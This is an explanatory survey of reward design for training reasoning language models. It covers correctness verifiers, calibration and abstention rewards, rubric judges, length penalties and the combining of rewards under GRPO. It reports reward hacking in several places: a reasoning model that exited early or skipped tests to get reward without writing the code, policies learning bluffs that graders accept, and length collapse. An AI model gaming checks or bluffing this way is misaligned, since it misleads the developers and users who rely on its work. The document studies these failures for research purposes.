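A language model can also act as the verifier, by judging whether the new answer is equivalent to the stored one. Aggarwal and colleagues found a strong model verifier crucial for training on their 248,000 problems, whose answers can take many equivalent forms. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models used as graders may occasionally mark a bluff as correct. A policy trained against such a grader can learn to produce the kinds of bluff it accepts.

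### Training on correctness alone

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much a model can learn from simple checks. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

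$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy part came from matching answers in mathematics and running test cases in programming. The format part rewarded the model for using the markers correctly. DeepSeek left out learned reward models because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

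DeepSeek tracked progress on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Over the training run, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. Random guessing can't account for these scores, since it would be right only one time in a thousand.

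The chains of thought grew longer during training, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach. DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit directly. Both became more common because they led to correct answers and no length penalty discouraged them. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

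Neither part of the reward penalized the poor readability and mixed languages mentioned earlier. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero also did less well at writing and at answering general questions, which DeepSeek attributes to the narrow focus of its training.

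### What the final answer doesn't show

A wrong method can give a right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/35 into 1/5, which is wrong. A verifier that compares only final answers gives the first calculation full reward, and training then reinforces the wrong method along with the answer.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fragile reasoning by sampling many answers to each problem. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. Training raised the model's average accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 71.0 to 76.2 per cent. But when they scored only the most common of 16 answers to each problem, training lowered accuracy from 81.2 to 80.2 per cent.

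The average can rise while the vote gets worse. Suppose a model's chance of solving one problem rises from 60 to 95 per cent, while its chance on another falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Its average improves, but the vote on the first problem was probably right already, and the vote on the second may now go to a wrong answer. The drop that Lee and colleagues found was about five problems in 500, and on two harder tests the vote improved along with the average, so this is modest evidence that a correctness reward can make a model less consistent on some problems.

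As a remedy, they rewarded chains of thought that another model could use. They cut each chain off at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length and had a smaller model finish it. The policy earned a further reward if the smaller model reached the right answer. On MATH-500, this raised average accuracy to 77.0 per cent and the accuracy of the 16-answer vote to 83.8 per cent. The further reward still checks a final answer, though, and a long enough excerpt may already contain that answer, so a chain of thought can help another model without being sound.

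A correctness reward also misses much of what makes an answer suit its reader. A tutor's explanation can be accurate and still baffle a twelve-year-old, or be so harsh that the child gives up. A letter of condolence has no stored correct answer to compare it with. Sometimes the verifier checks the answer to a different question from the one the user meant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. The prompt and response alone don't reveal the mistake. The model could ask what the user meant, but a verifier that accepts only a final answer would give the clarifying question a zero.

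### Passing the tests without doing the task

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that had learned to cheat during training on programming tasks. It made the program exit before all the tests had run, or skipped the tests. The checking software recorded a pass, and the model received the reward without writing the code the task required.

GRPO can make a trick like this spread quickly. If fifteen responses in a group of sixteen fail and one gets around the tests, that response gets the same large advantage as a rare correct solution would. The problem is worst on tasks that the model can't yet solve, where only the trick earns a reward. Developers can count an early exit as a failure or keep some tests hidden from the model. Each fix removes one trick, but the policy will learn another if it finds one that is easier than the task.

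### Why guessing pays

A model can also raise its score by guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

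Their argument is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare finished models, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward. Suppose a group contains ten responses of "I don't know" and six guesses, one of them right. The correct guess has a large positive advantage. The five wrong guesses have the same small negative advantage as the ten "I don't know" responses, so the reward doesn't favour admitting ignorance over being wrong.

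One solution is to subtract a penalty c for a wrong answer and leave "I don't know" at zero. The average reward for answering is then p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering improves the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question's instructions, as some school examinations do, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as required. They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination (plausible but false statements) would do little while most leaderboards continued to reward guessing.

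An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with two wrong answers and two "I don't know" responses, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1, −1, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are therefore −1 for each wrong answer and +1 for each "I don't know". With a penalty of 9, the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, and such groups were rare.

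He and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which kept the largest penalties from dominating training without changing the break-even point. As the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model had learned to adjust its caution, but its accuracy at the highest setting was still below the 90 per cent stated in the prompt. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which the model was right only about 5 per cent of the time when it had to answer every question.

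Penalising errors can also make a model too cautious. If the policy starts declining nearly every question, most groups will contain only "I don't know" responses. Groups with identical rewards provide no training signal, so the policy can't learn from them that some questions were worth answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to the case for penalising errors.

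### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing whether to answer, a model can always answer and say how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

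The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1 - q)^2 - (1 - p)q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term on the right is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30 per cent, and −0.4 if it states 100 per cent. The first term, p², rewards a model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that knowingly gives a wrong answer and states 0 per cent has perfectly accurate confidence but earns nothing, so an honest attempt always does at least as well.

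Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for the RLCR model. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent. In mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no change in accuracy.

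The correctness-only model had never practised stating its confidence, so RLCR was likely to improve on it somewhat. But prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests that most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict whether answers were right. This reduced the gap to 0.07 without any change to the reward, but it required running a second large model. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training and 0.40 for the original model. RLCR's gap was clearly smaller, but still too large for anyone to treat its stated percentages as accurate.

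RLCR depends on the balance between its correctness reward and its squared-error penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling the weight of the squared error changes the average reward for an honest attempt to p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would average −0.12 for trying and stating 30 per cent confidence, but would get 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0 per cent.

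Tan and colleagues observed this behaviour in a model with 3 billion parameters. On the hardest questions in their modified version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0 per cent with a correctness reward, 20.3 per cent with RLCR's weighting and 9.6 per cent with the double weight. Models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They were giving up on questions that they could sometimes have answered. The effect varied widely with the training data. On one set of mathematics problems, the double weight reduced accuracy almost to zero, and on another it made hardly any difference.

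He and colleagues also compared their own method with RLCR, discarding RLCR's answers whenever the stated confidence was below the threshold. Their method met the thresholds more closely with both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. It also had a better overall balance of right and wrong answers with 30 billion, but RLCR had the better balance with 4 billion. RLCR's confidence values came only in steps of 10 percentage points, so a user could not choose a threshold between them. But a stated confidence lets each reader decide how much risk to accept after seeing the answer.

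### Rubrics and model judges

For requests with no stored answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of things that a good response should do, and have a language model check each item. A rubric for a week of dinners might require every dish to be free of nuts, the ingredients to fit the budget and each meal to take less than half an hour. These requirements are much easier to check than whether the plan is good, and the reward can be the share that the plan meets. But the reward misses any quality that the rubric leaves out, such as variety, so a plan with the same bowl of rice every night would get full marks.

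A rubric can also favour the wrong behaviour. WildBench, the test of complex everyday requests, has a language model score responses from 1 to 10 against a rubric. Kalai and colleagues note that, as worded, the rubric seems to score "I don't know" below a "fair" answer that contains falsehoods. Training on such a score would encourage bluffing, as a simple correctness reward does.

Aggarwal and colleagues used checkable problems to train a language model as a judge that reasons before giving its verdict and works out its own criteria. They then had it compare several responses from the policy and used its verdicts as the reward. This worked better than either rule-based verifiers or ordinary reward models, including on instructions with no checkable answer. Training the judge on the policy's own responses also worked better than prompting a larger model to judge. This fits Gao and colleagues'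 finding that a learned reward fails mainly on responses unlike those in its training data. It also means that the judge needs further training as the policy changes, which DeepSeek avoided with R1-Zero. In a later stage of R1, DeepSeek used learned preferences only in the last 400 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Factual questions on everyday topics pose another difficulty for judges, because an answer can agree with its sources and still be wrong. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that states that the novel *1984* came out in 1949. An answer giving 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote it seems to match the document, but he wrote it in 1948. They trained a judge to decide first whether each sentence agrees with the documents, and then whether it is true.

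Even the best version of this judge scored only 0.34 at finding false sentences, on a scale where 1 means that it flags every false sentence and no true ones. Training a policy with its help still made answers more correct, by up to 30 per cent. The judge was difficult to train because about 87 per cent of the answers in the data were correct, so it could do well by approving nearly everything. When Ma and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct verdicts, it became worse at finding false sentences. They had to add a separate reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

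## Why reward shorter reasoning, and what does it cost?

A correctness reward doesn't depend on length, so a model gains from any extra checking that makes a right answer slightly more likely, however many tokens it takes. Developers add an efficiency reward to penalize token use, but this risks removing some tokens that the model needed.

### Why the chain of thought grows

R1-Zero's responses grew longer partly because of useful checking, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the way GRPO calculates the training signal may also have contributed. GRPO divides the signal from each response by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, as in the primes example, each token receives −0.00058 when the answer has 1,000 tokens and about −0.00015 when it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also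 favours short correct answers over long ones, so the net effect on length depends on how often the model is right.

The researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected version prevented this, and wrong answers became much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that growth in length came disproportionately from wrong answers. The bias can also make responses shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole response, correct answers tend to dominate each update and responses keep shrinking. Because the training method itself can affect length, a long chain of thought is weak evidence that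 a problem needed one.

### What overthinking costs

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as spending computation on thought tokens that bring little or no gain on simple questions. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions. The first solution took 39 tokens and was correct. Later ones checked the sum by subtraction, redid it in binary and Roman numerals, or repeated what the model had already written.

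Chen and colleagues then ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of school mathematics problems. In more than 92 per cent of the responses that reached the right answer, the first solution was already correct. Both models offered more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. On ASDiv, which has elementary-school problems, R1 averaged 845 tokens and scored 97.1 per cent, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model that gives a single solution, averaged 213 tokens and scored 96.3 per cent. On the harder MATH-500, R1 averaged 2,704 tokens and scored 96.4 per cent, while Qwen averaged 593 tokens and scored 86.8 per cent. R1 therefore led by less than one point on the easy test and nearly ten on the harder one, though the two models differ in more than response length. On the easy questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that wrote no thinking tokens answered between 81 and 97 per cent correctly.

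A model writes tokens one after another, so extra tokens take more time and cost more money. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second. QwQ's reply about 2 and 3 would cost 0.9 cents and take nine seconds, whereas its first solution alone would cost 0.04 cents and take 0.4 seconds. For ten million such questions a day, the full replies would cost about $90,000 and the first solutions alone about $3,900. Better engineering makes each token cheaper. In DeepSeek's latest Flash model, for example, the computation needed for one new token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). But a reply with twice as many tokens still takes roughly twice the computation to write.

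### Kimi k1.5 and relative length

One way to reward brevity is to compare each response with others to the same question. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, did this for a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If response i has L<sub>i</sub> tokens, and the shortest and longest responses in its group have L<sub>min</sub> and L<sub>max</sub>, the software computes

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{min}}}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{min}}}$$

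The fraction is the response's position between the shortest, at 0, and the longest, at 1. A correct response earns λ, and a wrong one earns λ or zero, whichever is lower. The software adds this, multiplied by a weight, to the correctness reward. A group with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens spans 4,000 tokens and gives these values:

| Length | Position | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
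|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets no reward for being short, so the policy can't earn a bonus by giving up quickly. But GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If all four answers are wrong, the average length reward is −0.125, which gives the three shorter answers an advantage of about +0.58 and the longest one −1.73. The policy therefore learns to make shorter attempts at questions it can't yet solve.

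The scale is also relative. If the shortest answer in a group had 1,000 tokens and the longest had 1,040, they would still earn 0.5 and −0.5 when correct, so the pressure to cut doesn't ease once responses are short. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, uses a fixed allowance instead. A successful run earns the full reward of 1 up to N tokens, and beyond that a run of n tokens earns

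$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

Each doubling of length past the allowance adds about 0.69α to the penalty. Failed runs receive no length penalty. Before applying the penalty, the software also discards groups whose runs all succeeded or all failed, so length is never the only thing that separates the responses in a group.

### A length that the user chooses

Some users want a quick estimate and others want a careful solution. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length given in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". During training, the software drew the target n<sub>gold</sub> at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The reward for a response of n<sub>y</sub> tokens was

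$$r = \mathbb{I}(y = y^*) - \alpha \, |n_{\text{gold}} - n_y|$$

where the first term is the correctness reward and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses its target by 500 tokens in either direction earns 0.85. A correct 4,000-token answer to a 100-token request earns −0.17, which is less than a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens. This version also makes the model fill its quota when a shorter answer would do.

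A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling:

$$r = \mathbb{I}(y = y^*) \cdot \text{clip}\left(\alpha (n_{\text{gold}} - n_y) + 0.5, \; 0, \; 1\right)$$

"Clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 if its length is at the ceiling, 0.65 if it is 500 tokens under and 0.35 if it is 500 tokens over. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of length.

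Aggarwal and Welleck applied these rewards to a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, an earlier method that cuts a model off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same model trained without length targets, and the exact version fell about 1 per cent short, mainly on AIME problems. At around 800 tokens per answer, L1-Max averaged 47.8 per cent on four mathematics tests, against 45.6 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o is a general model and L1 was trained specifically on competition mathematics.

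In mathematics, the average length was within about 3 per cent of the target, but long and short misses cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18 per cent, and longer training reduced it to 10 per cent. On questions unlike those in training, the average error was 20 to 40 per cent. Other developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained a reasoning model with both L1 rewards and ceilings from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek now controls reasoning effort during reinforcement learning with a penalty that is exponential in the number of tokens.

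### A learned score for conciseness

Counting tokens treats a repeated sentence and a vital step of the same length alike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained a small model to score conciseness instead. A larger model supplied the training scores, from 0.1 to 1, for about 66,000 solutions, marking them down for repetition, irrelevant steps and wordiness. If r is the correctness reward and c is the conciseness score, the full reward is

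$$R = r \left[1 + \alpha c \,(s + d)\right]$$

The term s starts at 1 and falls to about 0.37 by the end of training. The term d is e raised to the share of the group that is correct, so it ranges from 1 on the hardest questions to about 2.7 on the easiest. Halfway through training, on a question where half the group is correct, s + d is about 2.26. With α at 1, a correct answer receives a reward of about 3.0 if its conciseness score is 0.9 and about 1.7 if the score is 0.3. A wrong answer receives 0.

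Wang and colleagues compared this with the Kimi reward and with a reward that depends on length through a cosine curve. The averages over five tests were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B tokens | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3% | 745 | 15.9% | 697 |
| With Kimi reward | 35.9% | 424 | 13.3% | 98 |
| With cosine reward | 33.7% | 463 | 9.5% | 9 |
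| With conciseness reward | 42.5% | 597 | 16.4% | 425 |

For the Qwen model, the conciseness reward cut tokens by 20 per cent and raised average accuracy by 3.2 points (the "8.1%" in the paper's abstract is the relative gain). The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, because most of that gain came from AMC-23, where the rise from 42.5 to 55.0 per cent means the model solved five more of the 40 problems. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.5 on OlympiadBench.

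The cosine reward reduced the Llama model's responses to nine tokens, which leaves room for little more than the answer. Wang and colleagues call this length collapse and regard it as reward hacking, because in a similar run with the Qwen model the training reward kept rising while the responses shrank. Their comparison may be unfair to Kimi k1.5, however, because the version of its length penalty that they state applies from the start of training. Du and colleagues had found that the penalty slowed early training, so they switched it on later.

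A length penalty is risky early on because the model still gets most answers wrong, and the Kimi reward discourages its longest attempts, as the group of four wrong answers showed. The conciseness reward starts strong and fades, the opposite of Kimi's schedule, yet Wang and colleagues found that training worked less well without the fading. An early start may do less harm here because wrong answers all earn zero, so a group with only wrong answers has no effect. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports earlier evidence that penalising length only in correct answers makes training more stable, but describes the reason as an open question.

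### When shorter means less accurate

A length reward can favour less accurate reasoning even if it never gives a bonus for a short wrong answer. Suppose short attempts at a hard problem succeed 50 per cent of the time and long attempts 70 per cent, and the developer adds the Kimi reward at full weight. If these are the shortest and longest attempts in the group, a short one scores 1.5 when right and 0 when wrong, or 0.75 on average. A long one scores 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, or 0.2 on average, so training will favour the short attempts. With a weight of 0.2, the long attempts have the higher average, at 0.60 against 0.55.

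Developers try to preserve reasoning on hard problems by varying the length penalty with difficulty, which they estimate from the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, the Adaptive Length Penalty, which penalises length more on easy questions. But a question can look easy because the model currently reasons about it at length. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this penalty, both the reward and the response length collapsed.

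Another approach is to penalise particular steps. *APR* (2026) argues that a penalty on the whole response discourages necessary passages as well as redundant ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of applying the penalty. Penalising the whole response cut length by more than 56 per cent on average but lowered accuracy, by 3.9 per cent on MATH-500. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt performance on AIME. Spreading the total penalty evenly over the steps kept average accuracy at 53.4 per cent, using 4,676 tokens per response. Spreading it unevenly, which is the paper's own method, gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, a quarter fewer.

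### Steps that someone needed

A chain of thought can also help a student follow a solution or an overseer check how the model reached it. A reward based only on the answer and the length doesn't account for either use. Wang and colleagues asked their models to solve the inequality x²/(x − 3)² ≥ 0. The model trained on correctness alone worked through the signs of the numerator and denominator. The one trained with the cosine reward printed only the correct interval, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had worked the answer out or remembered it.

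Shorter reasoning seems to include less visible checking. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as common in L1's output, relative to length, at 4,096 tokens as at 512. These counts don't show whether the model checked its work properly, or whether overseers would catch fewer errors in the shorter version. Wang and colleagues' conciseness instructions directly penalize a solution for "additional confirmation or verification". This makes sense for adding 2 and 3, but less so for calculating a dosage.

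Reasoning can be made shorter without removing all of the model's checks. Chen and colleagues trimmed redundant solutions from QwQ's responses, kept some of the reflection, and trained QwQ on the result. The trained model used 48.6 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500 without losing accuracy.

### Longer answers and impatient users

Human raters and judge models often prefer longer answers, which may contain more useful detail or merely look more thorough. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the data for R1's helpfulness reward model was balanced so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset. This kept the reward model from doing well just by scoring longer answers higher, but it doesn't show how strong the length bias would otherwise have been.

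Evaluations need a similar correction. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but a judge picks the longer of two answers 65 per cent of the time. If A's answer is longer in 80 of 100 comparisons, A wins 52 of those and 7 of the other 20, so its win rate is 59 per cent. A length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to estimate the result if both answers were equally long, which here is 50 per cent. R1's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent in its last stage of reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek added preference rewards. Longer answers alone are unlikely to explain that gain, though the adjustment doesn't remove a judge's other biases, such as a preference for neat formatting.

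There is less evidence that users dislike long reasoning. Du and colleagues state that people often don't prefer overthinking, but give no data. Lambert observes that a very quick reply can seem less intelligent, which suggests that the acceptable wait depends on the question. Raters also don't necessarily judge the reasoning that causes the wait. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, so it did not directly reward shortening the chain of thought. Rewarding approval can therefore lengthen the final answer even while an efficiency reward shortens the reasoning, which users may never open.

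Token counts only approximate waiting time. *FrogNano* counts everything the model writes, including its commands to software tools, but not what the tools return. A 20-token command that starts a test run would add almost nothing to the penalty, even if the user had to wait ten minutes for the result.

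## How can approval, correctness and efficiency be combined in one reward?

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question with a known solution. A verifier checks whether each answer is correct, a reward model predicts on a scale from 0 to 1 how much people will like it, and the software records the compute used to write it as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Answer | Correctness | Approval | Cost |
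|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Answer A is correct and takes little compute, but it is blunt. Answer C is also correct and users like it more, but it takes four times as much compute. Answer B is wrong, yet users like it most. Whether A or C is better depends on the product, but a sensible reward should rank both above B.

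### Adding the signals up

The simplest method multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 for correctness, 0.5 for approval and −0.2 for cost, C scores 1.19, A scores 1.16, B scores 0.43 and D scores 0.13. If the developer changes the cost weight to −0.3, A comes first with 1.14 and C drops to 1.11. The two tie at −0.25. By choosing the weights, the developer decides how much extra cost to accept for a better-liked answer, perhaps without having thought about it.

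A sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. With the cost weight back at −0.2, an approval weight above 1.96 ranks the wrong answer B above the correct answer A, and a weight above 4.3 ranks B first. GRPO makes B more likely at any approval weight above 1.58, because it compares each answer with the group's average. At a weight of 1.7, for example, C scores 2.03, A scores 1.64 and B scores 1.51, but the average is 1.48, so training makes B more likely even though both correct answers scored higher.

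Adding a length term to another reward has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning with a rubric reward raised a model's accuracy on the CL-bench test from 22.8 to 24.6 per cent, but its responses became much longer. Adding a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and cut the reward to zero by 16,000 shortened the reasoning, but accuracy was only 20.9 per cent, lower than before any reinforcement learning.

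*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model trained on mathematics with a language model as judge. The model's responses had become drastically shorter during training, and adding a length penalty raised its best validation accuracy by 4.7 per cent. By the formula given, this penalty falls to zero once a response reaches a length of 200, so it discouraged very short responses, unlike the CL-bench penalty, which discouraged long ones.

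### Why a weight is not the same as influence

A reward affects GRPO only through the differences it creates within a group, so its influence in a sum depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. Among the four answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.19 for approval. Approval has half the weight of correctness but only about a fifth of the influence, because 0.5 × 0.19 is about 0.1, compared with 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for correctness. *Two is better than one* (2026) points out more generally that the reward with the higher variance dominates a sum, whatever balance the developer intended.

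The influence of each part of the reward can also change from one question to the next. If B and D had been correct too, with the same approval and cost as before, the four rewards would be 1.16, 1.43, 1.19 and 1.13. Correctness adds 1 to each reward and 1 to their average, so it cancels out, and only approval and cost determine the advantages. GRPO gives B an advantage of +1.70, while A, C and D get −0.57, −0.32 and −0.82.

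When every response in a group gets the same correctness reward, giving approval and efficiency smaller weights doesn't reduce their influence on the advantages. If the developer cuts both weights to a tenth, the differences between the rewards shrink to a tenth, but so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. The advantages stay the same, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes the same effect in a reward for correct answers that falls with length. Correct responses in a group can still have unequal advantages because their lengths differ.

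As a model improves, it produces more groups in which every answer is correct. Approval and efficiency then have more influence on training, even though the reward weights haven't changed. The same happens on questions that are too hard for the model. If all four answers in a group are wrong, the advantages are the same as if all four were right, and the policy learns to write the wrong answers that users like most. Discarding groups that are all right or all wrong, as FrogNano's developers did, avoids both problems but throws away data.

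Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that changing a reward's weight can also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the R1 family, which earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

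Staying under the limit is easier than solving competition problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped for a time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be one reason the weights have little effect. If all 16 answers in a group are correct and 15 are within the limit, the overlong one gets an advantage of about −3.9 at any positive length weight.

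### Separate prompts for each reward

A developer can use only one kind of reward for each prompt, which avoids adding different kinds together. For example, the developer can reward answers to mathematics problems for correctness and poems for user approval. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many points of approval a correct answer is worth. The balance between the two rewards depends on how many prompts of each kind the model trains on.

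This works if the developer sorts the prompts well. If the example question were grouped with the mathematics prompts, A and C would get a reward of 1, and B and D would get 0. If it were grouped with the general prompts, B would get the highest reward, 0.9, and A the lowest, 0.4. Many real requests belong in both groups. Someone who asks in a friendly chat whether two medicines are safe together needs a correct answer, but the developer may have no stored answer to check it against.

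The rewards also train the same policy, so what it learns on one kind of prompt can change its behaviour on another. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to follow instructions, chat and use tools. When a training stage covered only one of these capabilities, the policy often learned to exploit that capability's reward and became worse at things the stage did not cover. The developers therefore mixed all three kinds of task in every stage.

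### Training in stages

Developers can also apply the rewards one after another. *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) trained a model that handles images as well as text, first using reinforcement learning with a length reward to prevent wordy output, then using selected preference data to suit the model to practical use. Each stage is easier to monitor than a mixture of rewards, and the developer can end a stage when its test results stop improving.

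A later training stage can undo an earlier one. Suppose a correctness stage trains the policy until 95 per cent of its answers are right, and an approval stage follows. A group of 16 answers still has a 56 per cent chance of including at least one wrong answer. If that answer is as pleasing as B, it gets the highest reward in the group, and the policy starts to drift back towards it. A KL penalty slows the drift, but mixing some correctness prompts into the approval stage, as DeepSeek did with R1, is a more direct remedy.

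### How DeepSeek trained R1 on preferences

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards alone. DeepSeek put R1 through two stages of reinforcement learning with a round of fine-tuning in between, and brought in preferences only in the second. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the second stage's reward as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The first term is the rule-based reward from R1-Zero. The second is a reward model's score plus a reward for correct formatting. The third is a reward for keeping the chain of thought in the intended language. The formula weights the three terms equally, but DeepSeek applied the first only to mathematics, programming and logic problems, the second only to general prompts, and the third to both. Each general prompt came from either a helpfulness or a safety dataset, which determined the reward model that scored it. The formula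 has no term for length or cost.

The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, but the safety model scored both the summary and the chain of thought, because harmful material could appear in either. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

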